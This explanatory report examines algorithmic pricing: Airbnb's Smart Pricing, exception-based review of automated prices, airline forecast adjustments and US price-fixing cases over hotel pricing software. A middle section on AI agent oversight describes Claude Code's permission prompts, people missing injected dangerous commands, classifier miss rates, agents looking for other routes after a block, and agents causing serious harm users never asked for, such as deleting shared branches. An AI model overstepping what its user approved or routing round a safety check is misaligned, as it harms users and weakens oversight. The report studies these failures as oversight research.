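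Pellicano also denies that Airbnb wanted the lowest possible prices. She says her team worried that hosts who were booked too often at their minimum price might burn out and leave. The team also tracked "booking regret", the money a host would have lost by following the suggestion on a night she had booked at a higher price. If she got $120 and the model would have suggested $105, the regret was $15. This measure penalises suggestions that are too low, which is evidence that Airbnb cared about hosts' earnings. But it leaves out their costs. If a host gets $60 for a night that costs her $65, a suggestion of $60 has a regret of zero, even though she loses $5.

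### Did the suggestions lower hosts' profits?

Kim's dissertation tries to answer this with a model of hosts who don't know whether the algorithm works for them or for Airbnb. Each month, a host in the model keeps her standard price, sets her own prices by hand, or uses Smart Pricing. She believes that:

suggested price = best price × (1 + bias + noise)

The algorithm uses more information about seasonal demand than a seller has, so its suggestion is useful to her, but she has to guess how much of it is bias. At the end of a month in which she saw the suggestions, she compares them with the prices that demand would have justified. If the suggestions were too low, she revises her estimate of the bias and becomes less likely to use the tool.

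Airbnb's suggested prices averaged about $263, which was $14.85 (5%) less than the hosts' own average of about $278. Kim could observe suggestions only for listings that used the tool and reconstructed the rest from a paper by Airbnb's engineers. These reconstructions were off by 7% on average, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Kim then used estimates of guests' demand and hosts' costs to calculate profits. In 42.5% of the monthly observations, the host would have earned less with the suggested price than with her standard one. The suggested price yielded 18.3% less profit on average than the best possible price.

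This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings, but the two results are partly compatible. If hosts were worse off in 42.5% of cases, they did at least as well in the other 57.5%. The 18.3% figure compares the tool with a perfect price, which few hosts would have found without it. Costs probably don't explain the rest of the disagreement. Kim estimates that costs are about 36% of the price for the median listing. At that level, the average changes that Zhang and colleagues measured would still have raised profit by about 5%, excluding Airbnb's fee.

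Kim's cost estimates are the weakest part of the argument. Kim assumes that hosts who set their own prices set them correctly, and works backwards to the cost that would justify each price. Suppose a host charges $140 because she overestimates what guests will pay, when $120 would earn her more. Kim's method would overestimate her costs to justify the $140, and a suggestion of $120 would then look biased against her. Some of the bias Kim found may therefore be hosts' own overpricing. Kim also calls several of the estimates provisional. The dissertation is reasonable evidence that Smart Pricing was wrong for many hosts in many months, but much weaker evidence of how much it cost them.

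### Why so many hosts leave it off

Hosts most often say they reject Smart Pricing because they distrust it. Kim found that most posts about the tool on a hosts' forum complained that its prices were far too low, and Pellicano says that hosts would ignore a tool that seemed to serve Airbnb's goals. But people who post on forums are probably more annoyed than most hosts. Kim estimates that hosts began with almost no suspicion, expecting suggestions about 2.5% *above* the best price, and that more accurate beliefs about the bias would have reduced adoption by only 1.66% and raised hosts' profit by 0.49%. If that is right, distrust explains some refusals but not why adoption was low from the start. Algorithm aversion doesn't explain the low initial adoption either, because most hosts never tried the tool and so never saw it make mistakes.

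Inertia fits the data better. Hosts in Kim's sample switched Smart Pricing on or off in only about 2% of monthly observations. The model explains this with a switching cost of $84.10, although Airbnb charges nothing and the settings take minutes to change. The figure presumably includes the effort of learning how the tool works and the fact that many hosts never think about it. Before counting the cost of extra bookings, a white host who gained the average $5.22 a day would have recovered $84.10 in about 16 days, and a Black host who gained $13.92 a day in about six. A host who expected those gains would have had little reason not to turn the tool on.

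Huang's evidence from San Francisco suggests that part of the difficulty is working out what to charge. Airbnb's standard page let hosts set a basic price, a weekend price, and then individual prices night by night. In 2019 Airbnb added a last-minute discount that hosts could set once and leave to run. Some hosts used it, but most still didn't lower their prices as the date approached, so tedious clicking was probably not the only obstacle. Huang estimates that about half of hosts find it too hard to work out how prices should change over time, and another 35% can do it but find frequent changes too much trouble. Only about 15% set prices that respond fully to the date and to new information, and Huang thinks they use some kind of software to do it.

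Doing nothing can also be sensible. Kim estimates that setting prices by hand costs a host $2.23 a day in effort. Setting them perfectly would raise profit by an average of $8.78 a day, but the median gain is only $1.80, so the effort isn't worth it for a typical listing. Other hosts want something besides revenue. Pellicano describes casual hosts who wouldn't let their homes below a certain price, hosts who believed that low prices attracted careless guests, and hosts who took the price as a sign of how much people liked their home. The belief about careless guests is a prejudice unless the host has learned it from experience, in which case it is private information.

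The racial difference in adoption is the best evidence against the view that sellers who ignore suggested prices are mostly right to do so. Black hosts who adopted gained more than twice as much as white hosts who did, so if hosts had decided based on expected gains, Black hosts should have been more likely to adopt. They weren't, and nobody has established why.

The studies suggest that most hosts who don't use Smart Pricing have never made a considered decision to refuse it, so a low adoption rate is poor evidence that small sellers are exercising judgement. The conflict over commission matters most for hosts with high costs and for those who have watched the suggestions closely enough to notice a pattern.

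### Splitting the decision between host and platform

Letting the platform set every price would get around sellers' inertia, but it can leave sellers worse off. Huang simulated this for Airbnb in San Francisco, using software that maximised each listing's revenue. Prices fell, and guests and Airbnb gained, but most hosts lost because the software ignored the cost of their time. Huang also describes an experiment by Filippas and colleagues on a car-rental marketplace that moved from owners' prices to central ones. Prices fell there too, and revenue rose, but many owners left.

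In Huang's simulations, a better page for entering prices would help only a little, because it wouldn't make the problem easier to think about. The design that worked best lets the platform decide how prices vary from night to night and the host decide their general level. For example, if the software sets a festival night 50% above the host's base price and a quiet Tuesday 20% below it, a host with a base price of $120 charges $180 and $96. If hosting at $96 isn't worth her time, she can raise the base price to $130, and the prices become $195 and $104.

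The host then sets only the base price, the part she knows best, so Airbnb's preference for lower prices can't affect the overall level. In the simulations, guests, hosts and Airbnb all came close to the results they would get if hosts could price perfectly. Smart Pricing's minimum gives a host some of the same protection, but only on nights when the suggestion falls below it. On other nights, the software sets both the level and the variation. The study did not test Huang's design in practice, and a host who set a poor base price would get every night wrong.

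Airbnb seems to be making its price recommendations easier to accept. On an earnings call in August 2026, chief executive Brian Chesky announced a new AI pricing model that will let hosts accept its recommendations with one tap (Wahi, *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model*). He called better pricing one of the company's biggest levers for growth. Finance chief Ellie Mertz said that "in many cases" Airbnb encourages hosts to lower their prices, and in others it tries to stop them charging too little. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes work at Airbnb to measure how sensitive guests are to price, with the aim of improving its pricing tools. Better measurements would help predict how many nights a price cut will fill, but they wouldn't include the host's cost per night.

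Wahi notes that Airbnb can't see a host's bookings on other websites. Wahi's publisher belongs to PriceLabs, which sells competing software, so it has a commercial reason to doubt Airbnb's advice, but the point is correct. A more serious concern is that Airbnb controls where a listing appears in search results. In February 2026 it tested offering selected hosts a higher ranking in return for a 20% discount. Airbnb hasn't said whether accepting the new model's recommendations will affect ranking. If it does, a host who refuses a price risks having fewer guests see the listing, even if refusing is as easy as accepting.

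## Can a person check thousands of automated decisions?

Nobody can carefully check thousands of prices one at a time. Someone who spent an eight-hour day on 10,000 prices would have less than three seconds for each. Zalando's pricing managers approve overrides in batches. Other firms use a rule to choose which prices a person sees, or have people adjust the forecasts that go into the software instead of the prices that come out. These methods save time, but most prices still take effect without anyone checking them individually.

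### How a rule picks out prices

In exception-based review, a rule compares each of the software's prices with what is considered normal. A person checks the prices that are too far from normal, and the rest take effect without human review.

Suppose a hotel group flags a room when its price changes by more than 10% in a day, when its price differs by more than 20% from the average at nearby hotels, or when the demand forecast is very uncertain. The first test flags a room that goes from €120 to €138 in a day, a rise of 15%. The second flags a room at €130 when nearby hotels average €100, even if its price hasn't changed for a month. The third flags a room when the forecast ranges from 10 to 60 rooms sold, because a price that suits demand for 60 rooms would be much too high if demand were only 10.

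Someone also has to decide how far from normal a case must be before it is flagged. Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, compared several ways of doing this for airlines and railways. A simple one is to flag the most extreme few per cent, but its weakness is that it always flags the same share of cases. A rule that flags the highest and lowest 1% of 10,000 price changes flags 200 both on a day when nothing is wrong and on a day when a broken data feed has spoiled 1,000. A rule based on a fixed distance from the usual price would flag more on the bad day, but the reviewer would need time to check them all.

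Rennie and colleagues' own method tracks how bookings build up over time. Suppose a train has usually sold 40 seats a month before departure and sells 100 in total, but one departure has already sold 70 by then. The method projects that departure's bookings forward to the day it leaves, compares the whole curve with those of other departures, and flags the departure if its curve is unusually far from the rest. In simulations, this found unusual demand more reliably than the simpler rules did, and correcting the forecast in time raised revenue. However, the researchers knew the true demand in their simulations, which a real railway would not.

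A rule can also rank the cases it flags. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) describes a list that puts the most severe cases first, so an analyst who runs out of time has at least seen those. It also warns against checking only journeys with many bookings, because analysts would then regularly miss unusual demand on smaller ones.

### Following 200 wrong prices through the process

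Suppose a retailer's software sets 10,000 prices, 200 of them wrong, and a rule flags 300 prices for a person to review. The flagged prices include 120 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer corrects 70% of those, or 84. That leaves 116 wrong prices. She reviewed 36 of them and let them through. The rule never flagged the other 80, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed them.

She also looks at 180 prices that were right. If she changes 5% of them for the worse, she adds nine errors, and the total rises to 125. In general:

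errors left = all wrong prices − (wrong prices flagged × share corrected) + (right prices flagged × share spoiled)

The retailer might try to catch more errors by lowering the threshold so that the rule flags smaller departures from normal. Suppose it now flags 1,000 prices, including 160 of the wrong ones.

| | Original rule | Looser rule, equally accurate reviewer | Looser rule, less accurate reviewer |
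|---|---|---|---|
| Prices flagged | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong prices flagged | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| Share of these corrected | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong prices corrected | 84 | 112 | 80 |
| Wrong prices left | 116 | 88 | 120 |
| Right prices spoiled (5%) | 9 | 42 | 42 |
| Total errors | 125 | 130 | 162 |

If the reviewer stayed as accurate and never spoiled a good price, the looser rule would cut the remaining errors from 116 to 88. But in an eight-hour day she would have 29 seconds for each flagged price instead of 96. If she corrects less than 52.5% of the 160 wrong prices she sees, she fixes fewer than the 84 she fixed under the original rule. She also sees more good prices. If she spoils 5% of the good prices she sees, the looser rule leaves slightly more errors than the original, even if she corrects the same share of wrong prices as before.

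In both of the looser cases, the rule catches 80% of the errors instead of 60%, so a retailer that judged the system by that figure would think it had improved.

The table counts all errors equally, which may understate the value of the original rule. If the rule flags large price changes, most of the 80 errors it misses are probably small. In that case, the 42% of errors that the reviewer fixed could account for most of the money at stake.

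### How airline analysts handle the volume

Airlines have priced seats with software for decades, so their practice is a useful guide. Rennie and colleagues found that airline and railway analysts checked booking patterns by hand and used intuition to decide whether something was unusual. They then adjusted the data, the forecast or the number of seats on sale at each fare. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Rennie and colleagues cite a 2003 study at US Airways that credited analysts with about 3% of the additional revenue earned during the study.

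The best evidence on what analysts change comes from Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*. A large American airline gave them two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights, along with the code of its pricing software. One department chooses the possible fares for each route, and another forecasts demand. The software then sets the number of seats to sell at each fare every day. Even for the smallest flights in the study, this involves more than 1.5 million separate allocations.

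Analysts therefore work mostly on the forecasts, which they can adjust in seven ways. The most common is to scale demand up or down on many routes at once, so a single decision can change the fares on many flights. In a 2022 revision of the paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues quote an advertisement for revenue managers at Universal's theme parks. The job includes checking the system's output for "forecast and optimization anomalies", which is closer to exception-based review. They say the airline works in a similar way, but the adjustments they measured were mostly broad.

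Analysts also deliberately inflated the demand forecasts they gave the software because they knew it tended to sell seats too cheaply. On average, the forecasts were 15% higher than actual demand. The gap was nearly 25% about twelve weeks before departure and shrank to 8% near the departure date.

The trick works because of how the software saves seats for later. Its method builds on Littlewood's rule, which an employee of the British airline BOAC devised in 1972. In the simplest case, leisure travellers book early at a cheap fare and business travellers book late at an expensive one. The airline should hold back another seat for a business traveller as long as:

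chance of selling that seat later > cheap fare ÷ expensive fare

With fares of $100 and $250, the airline holds back a seat if it has more than a 40% chance (100/250) of selling it for $250. If it expects 20 business travellers on average, and their number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for random arrivals), it holds back 21 seats. If analysts inflate the forecast by 15%, to 23 travellers, it holds back 24. That leaves 76 cheap seats on a 100-seat plane instead of 79, so the cheap fare sells out sooner.

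Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that the analysts inflated the forecasts by close to the best amount for this software. In their simulations, lower forecasts would have reduced revenue, and raising the inflated forecasts by another 50% would have added less than 1% to revenue. This is good evidence that people can improve prices without checking each one. But the analysts were compensating for known faults in the software, so it doesn't show that they could find new ones this way.

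Hortaçsu and colleagues also found in simulations that removing fares that look too low can reduce revenue. By the airline's own demand estimates, 38% of flights had fares so low that raising them would have lost few passengers and increased revenue. A reviewer might reasonably flag these fares as errors, but removing such fares from the menus reduced simulated revenue by about 5%. The demand estimates ignored the other flights a passenger could take, and the analysts had already inflated the forecasts to push fares up. A reviewer who corrects flagged prices therefore needs to know what others have already done to offset the same problem. The simulations covered only routes on which no other airline flew nonstop, so the effect could differ where there is more competition.

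### Errors that the rules miss

Small errors can add up to a large sum if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a fault raises the rent on 10,000 apartments from $1,500 to $1,515. A rule that flags changes above 3% would miss all of them, although tenants would pay an extra $150,000 a month. A rule that flags the most extreme 1% of rents would miss the fault too, because raising every rent by the same percentage doesn't change their order, and the rule would flag the same apartments as before. Zillow's alleged overlays would have been hard to find this way for the same reason.

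A better check is to look at the average. Suppose daily price changes normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 4%. If the changes are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average over 10,000 prices is:

4% ÷ √10,000 = 0.04%

An average rise of 1% is 25 times that, so it would stand out at once. Real price changes are related, since a holiday weekend can raise demand everywhere, so the average varies more than it would if they were independent. A 1% rise in the average should still be easier to notice than a 1% change in any one price.

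A rule based on daily changes can miss slow drift, as can the daily limits on auto-accept. Drift can also shift the rule's baseline. If the rule compares this week's prices with those of the past three months, a price that has crept up all that time will look ordinary. Rennie and colleagues point out a similar effect in forecasting, where unusual demand that nobody identifies stays in the data used for future forecasts.

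A fault that is always present is even harder to find. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that the airline's software often worked from out-of-date menus and assigned seats to fares that no longer existed. This happened in 11.7% of observations and recurred on about a third of routes. A rule that flags sudden changes would miss the error on those routes because it was normal there.

Comparing a price with competitors' prices won't reveal a mistake that the competitors also made. Suppose a city moves its annual trade fair from May to June, but every hotel's software still has it listed in May. All the hotels then charge €130 in May for a room that should cost €100, so no price stands out. Landlords who use the same pricing software could have the same problem, since a rent that is too high may match the rent across the street. Forecast uncertainty doesn't help much either, because the software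 estimates it from its data. If the data contain the wrong date for the fair, the estimated uncertainty can be low even though the forecast is wrong.

### Finding errors when they are rare

Exception-based review saves time and also gives the reviewer a list with a higher proportion of errors. In the worked example, 2% of all prices were wrong, compared with 40% of flagged prices, or 16% under the looser rule. The higher proportion matters because people seem to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

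The largest recent experiment on this involved an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps. Claude Code, a software-writing agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

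Testers also did worse as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests. If the testers refused harmless requests about as often, they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous request than a harmless one by the end of a long session.

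The result is much worse than in Skitka's flight experiment, where students with a computer aid missed about 40% of the events that the aid failed to report. But the testers had less reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects and knew they were in a study. Anthropic also used the results to justify asking users for permission less often. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss a rare and obvious danger, but it probably overstates how often a manager would miss a bad price that could cost her own firm money.

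A human reviewer adds little to an automated check if both miss the same errors. Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands past a classifier, a second AI system that checks whether an action is safe. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 it missed. If people had reviewed everything the classifier let through and behaved as they did in the test, the total blocked would have risen only to 943.

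### What users approve for AI agents

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93% and said users suffered from "approval fatigue". As with price recommendations, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The experiment with testers is better evidence that people aren't reading closely, because it shows how they respond to a request they should refuse.

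The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. A plan is a larger decision and comes up less often, so people probably take more time over it. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake. Even so, the difference suggests that a reviewer could be more useful to a firm checking the pricing strategy for a season than checking each of 10,000 prices.

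Many users stop approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In another study, from February 2026, Anthropic looked at how this changes with experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the figure for new users' automatic approvals, and Blockchain News gives the full comparison between new and experienced users.

| | New users | Experienced users |
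|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users therefore approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often while it works. This could be a sensible way to supervise it, since they may have learned when it tends to go wrong. But new users have less need to interrupt if they are already approving each action, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. An interruption may also come after the harmful action. The move to automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean growing trust, either. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026) that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may simply have taken a while to change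 the setting.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for users on several of its plans. Auto mode is a form of exception-based review and requires the same choice of threshold as a pricing rule. According to Anthropic, a quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of 52 real cases.

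When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. The user therefore sees few of the exceptions in auto mode.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of the code. The agent could take this to include branches on a shared server, even if she meant only those on her own computer. Asking her could help in this case, because only she knows what she meant.

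Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness as pricing records, because users chose the mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

These figures mostly concern coding, not buying or pricing. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, whereas a landlord can't easily cancel a lease that a tenant has signed at the wrong rent. A command can also be obviously dangerous, while a rent that is 4% too high looks much like a correct one. The closest case to pricing in Anthropic's account is Adobe, which uses agents to update the pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries and has engineers review the finished changes. Those agents have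 to display prices correctly, which is easier to check than whether the prices are good.

### Signing spending limits in advance

An agent that buys things could ask its user to approve every purchase, or the user could sign limits in advance and let the agent spend within them.

Suppose an office manager has an agent order supplies. She signs a digital document that allows up to $100 per order and $1,500 per month, at three named suppliers, for the next 30 days. The payment company checks each order against these terms and refuses any that breaks them. The terms still apply if the agent makes a mistake or a fraudulent website misleads it, because the agent can't change them.

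Suppose the agent places 20 orders of $60 each in a month, and two are mistakes. It also tries to pay $5,000 to a fraudulent seller. If the manager approves purchases one by one and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Approving each purchase | Limits signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Requests she reads | 21 | None |
| Average loss from the two mistakes | $104 | $120 |
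| Average loss from the fraud | $4,320 | $0 |
| Total | $4,424 | $120 |

She would have to catch about 98% of bad purchases to do as well as the limits in that month. In a month with no fraud, approving each purchase would save her $16, as long as she didn't refuse orders the office needed. Signed limits therefore work well against large losses but don't prevent small ones. The agent could pay $95 for paper that costs $60 elsewhere and stay within the terms. At worst, it could waste the full $1,500, but she would have known that figure when she signed.

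The limits also have to be tight enough to matter, and people don't always set them that way. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands without a request for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules amounted to nearly the same thing. An office manager tired of requests might likewise raise her limit from $100 to $10,000 per order. The new limit would have let the fraudulent payment through unless the monthly total or the list of suppliers stopped it.

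She could also combine the two methods by having the agent ask her only about orders over $100. She might then get one request a month, for a $250 chair, and have time to read it. This is exception-based review with a cap on the total, so the agent could not spend more than $1,500 that month even if she approved the chair without looking.

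## Does freedom to reject a price answer a price-fixing claim?

Freedom to reject a recommended price does not by itself defeat a price-fixing claim in the United States. Competitors who agree to use recommended prices can break the law even if each may refuse any price. But if a firm can refuse prices and often does, it is harder to prove that it agreed to follow them.

Most rulings so far came early in a case, when the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Plaintiffs who win at that stage can then seek evidence for those claims.

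### What Section 1 requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against price fixing, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. A plaintiff has to show that two or more parties made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A hotel that raises its prices on its own doesn't violate Section 1, however high they go. Neither do ten hotels that raise their prices because each has noticed the others doing it, which lawyers call parallel conduct.

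Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, so the court presumes harm and hears no justification. Under the rule of reason, renters would have to prove that the software harmed competition in a particular market, and landlords could reply that better forecasts fill more apartments. Renters would only have to prove the price-fixing agreement under the per se rule.

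Lawsuits over pricing software usually allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, and its contracts with customers are the spokes. Those contracts don't connect the customers to each other, so plaintiffs also need a "rim", an agreement among the customers. Competitors rarely write such an agreement down, so courts let plaintiffs rely on parallel conduct together with other signs of collusion, such as a motive to collude, behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or an exchange of confidential information.

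In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a case about software for landlords, ten property managers and the vendor responded to the price-fixing claim by arguing that the managers had "independently decided" to use the product, Multifamily Dive reported. The freedom to reject a price adds a second independent decision, because a manager who chose the software still chooses whether to follow each price.

### Two casino cases about the same software

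Two federal appeals courts have considered this defence in cases about GuestREV, a program that recommends hotel room prices. Rainmaker developed the program, and Cendyn, a hotel technology company, bought Rainmaker in 2019. Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost their case, while guests in Atlantic City won the right to continue theirs.

The Las Vegas guests claimed first that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its prices, and second that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. A trial judge dismissed both claims, and the guests abandoned the first on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to assume in its August 2025 opinion (FindLaw, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*) that the hotels had no agreement with each other.

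On that assumption, the court found nothing that restrained competition for hotel rooms. A licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but it didn't limit what the hotel could charge. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but each still wants to take guests from the others. The guests pointed out that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate. The court answered that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or because accepting is easy.

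The court said in a footnote that freedom to refuse recommendations does not protect hotels from liability, because an agreement among competitors to follow even non-binding recommendations would be unlawful. It also said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data among them. It left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to someone else. That question could matter for auto-accept, although a landlord who can switch the setting off at any time hasn't really bound itself.

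In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute criticised the panel for creating a new category of agreements that escape the rule of reason. The worry is reasonable because many firms sign separate contracts with the same vendor. The full court refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026.

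The Atlantic City guests kept their claim that the hotels agreed with each other. A trial judge dismissed it in 2024, partly because the hotels had the final say over their prices. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss.

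| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Plaintiffs dropped this claim on appeal | Plaintiffs kept this claim |
| Confidential data | Plaintiffs did not allege that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | Plaintiffs allege that every hotel's data did |
| Acceptance | Cendyn advertised 90%, but the record does not show these hotels' own rate | Plaintiffs allege that the hotels accepted 90% |
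| Overrides | Staff needed permission, but plaintiffs did not say who had it | Only select staff had permission, and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode |

No one disputed that the Atlantic City hotels had the right to override the recommended prices, but the plaintiffs allege that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances". The Third Circuit held that the right to override didn't answer the claim, because competitors who agree on prices have fixed them, even if they don't always stick to them. It added that a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommended prices.

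Differences in what the plaintiffs alleged could explain both decisions, although the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) calls them a split between the courts. The Ninth Circuit said that an agreement among the hotels to follow Cendyn's prices would harm competition, and the Atlantic City plaintiffs allege that kind of agreement. The courts do differ in how suspicious they are of shared software. The Ninth Circuit saw it mainly as a tool for competing, while the Third Circuit stressed how easily it could replace the meetings and phone calls of an old-fashioned cartel.

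### Would a casino hotel acting alone keep its prices high?

The Third Circuit gave a lot of weight to the economics of casinos. A casino hotel has an unusually strong reason to cut prices on empty rooms, because guests also gamble.

Suppose an ordinary hotel and a casino hotel each spend $30 to service an occupied room. Each fills 70 rooms at $150 a night and 85 at $120. The casino hotel also earns an average of $80 per occupied room from its guests' gambling.

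| | Price of $150 | Price of $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hotel's profit | $8,400 | $7,650 |
| Casino hotel's profit | $14,000 | $14,450 |

The ordinary hotel should keep the higher price, but the casino hotel should cut it. The plaintiffs allege that between 2017 and 2019, occupancy in Atlantic City fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%, and that the hotels kept following the software instead of cutting prices. They also quote a former Cendyn executive who encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The judges wrote that collusion was the only explanation they could think of for this behaviour.

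There is at least one other explanation, which the court discusses in the same opinion. In a market with few sellers, each knows that its rivals will notice a price cut and match it. If rivals matched the casino's cut to $120, it might fill only 75 rooms, for a profit of $12,750, less than it would have made at $150. Hotels that foresee this can all keep prices high without agreeing to. The Third Circuit acknowledged that a motive to collude and a failure to cut prices may prove little in such markets, but it thought the casino business and the alleged exchange of data made this case different.

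The price figures are also less striking than they first appear. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, but American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period. One of the accused hotels, the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, showed no clear trend in its prices and mostly filled more rooms over time. The claim is still plausible despite these facts, and that was all the court had to decide. At a trial, the plaintiffs' economists would face serious questions about them.

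### How much does a 90% acceptance rate prove?

The two appeals courts drew different conclusions from similar acceptance figures. The Ninth Circuit thought a 90% acceptance rate could reflect trust or convenience, while the Third Circuit thought it supported an inference of agreement. Both can be right, because a high acceptance rate can be evidence of an agreement without coming close to proving one.

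Courts don't put numbers on such inferences, but an example shows the logic. Suppose that, before hearing about acceptance, a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the hotels had an agreement. Among hotels with an agreement, 80% would show an acceptance rate as high as 90%. Among hotels that simply trusted the software, 40% would. After learning of the 90% rate, the judge should put the chance of an agreement at:

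(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = one in three

The acceptance rate makes an agreement more likely, but still less than 50% likely. That might be enough to let the plaintiffs search the hotels' records, since a claim at this stage needs to be plausible rather than probable, but it would not be enough to win a trial. If hotels that simply trusted the recommendations were as likely as colluding hotels to accept 90% of them, the rate would not change the judge's estimate.

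Hotels acting alone do copy software recommendations closely, which supports the Ninth Circuit's explanation. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, managers copied the recommendation exactly in about two-thirds of their price changes, although no neighbouring hotel used the same vendor. But these managers usually left old prices in place, so their copying is only partly comparable with a 90% rate in a system that uploads recommendations automatically.

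The 90% figure may also be unreliable, which is a more basic problem. In both cases the plaintiffs attribute it to Cendyn's own statements about its clients, and neither opinion defines how close a price had to be to the recommendation to count as accepted. RealPage has reported acceptance rates of both 80–95% and under 50% for its own software, and Cendyn's records might also show a much lower rate.

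Alston & Bird lists a high rate of compliance with recommendations as one source of legal risk for companies that use pricing software. A company could respond by encouraging its staff to think harder about each price, or by having them enter $199 whenever the software recommends $200, which would reduce the exact-match rate to zero. Courts need to know whether the hotels kept following recommendations when rejecting them would have earned more money, which a single percentage can't show.

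### Agreeing on a starting price

US antitrust enforcers argue that competitors who jointly use an algorithm to set recommended or starting prices can violate Section 1 even if their final prices differ (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). The Department of Justice made the same argument to the Ninth Circuit in the Las Vegas case.

An agreement on starting prices might raise what buyers pay even if sellers remain free to discount. Suppose that all the car dealers in a city normally start bargaining at $20,000 for a model, and that buyers talk them down by $500 to $1,500. The dealers then agree to start at $21,000. If buyers bargain as before, they pay $19,500 to $20,500 instead of $18,500 to $19,500. Every final price differs from the starting price, and the dealers still compete over discounts, but every buyer pays $1,000 more. Even if buyers bargain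 away half the increase, each pays an extra $500.

In *Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960), the Ninth Circuit upheld the criminal conviction of a California dealers' association that had circulated a price list to its members. The list was not binding, and dealers used it only as a starting point. The court held that this was still price fixing, because the dealers had agreed to use the list.

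The Third Circuit relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to stop its price from falling. They had not agreed to charge a uniform price, but the Court held that they had fixed prices by interfering with the market. In *Masonite* (1942), makers of building board had each signed a contract with a rival, Masonite, to sell its board at prices Masonite set. Each knew that others had signed similar contracts. The Court found an unlawful combination even though the contracts were separate. That arrangement looks much like the hub and spokes of a software case, except that Masonite's prices were binding.

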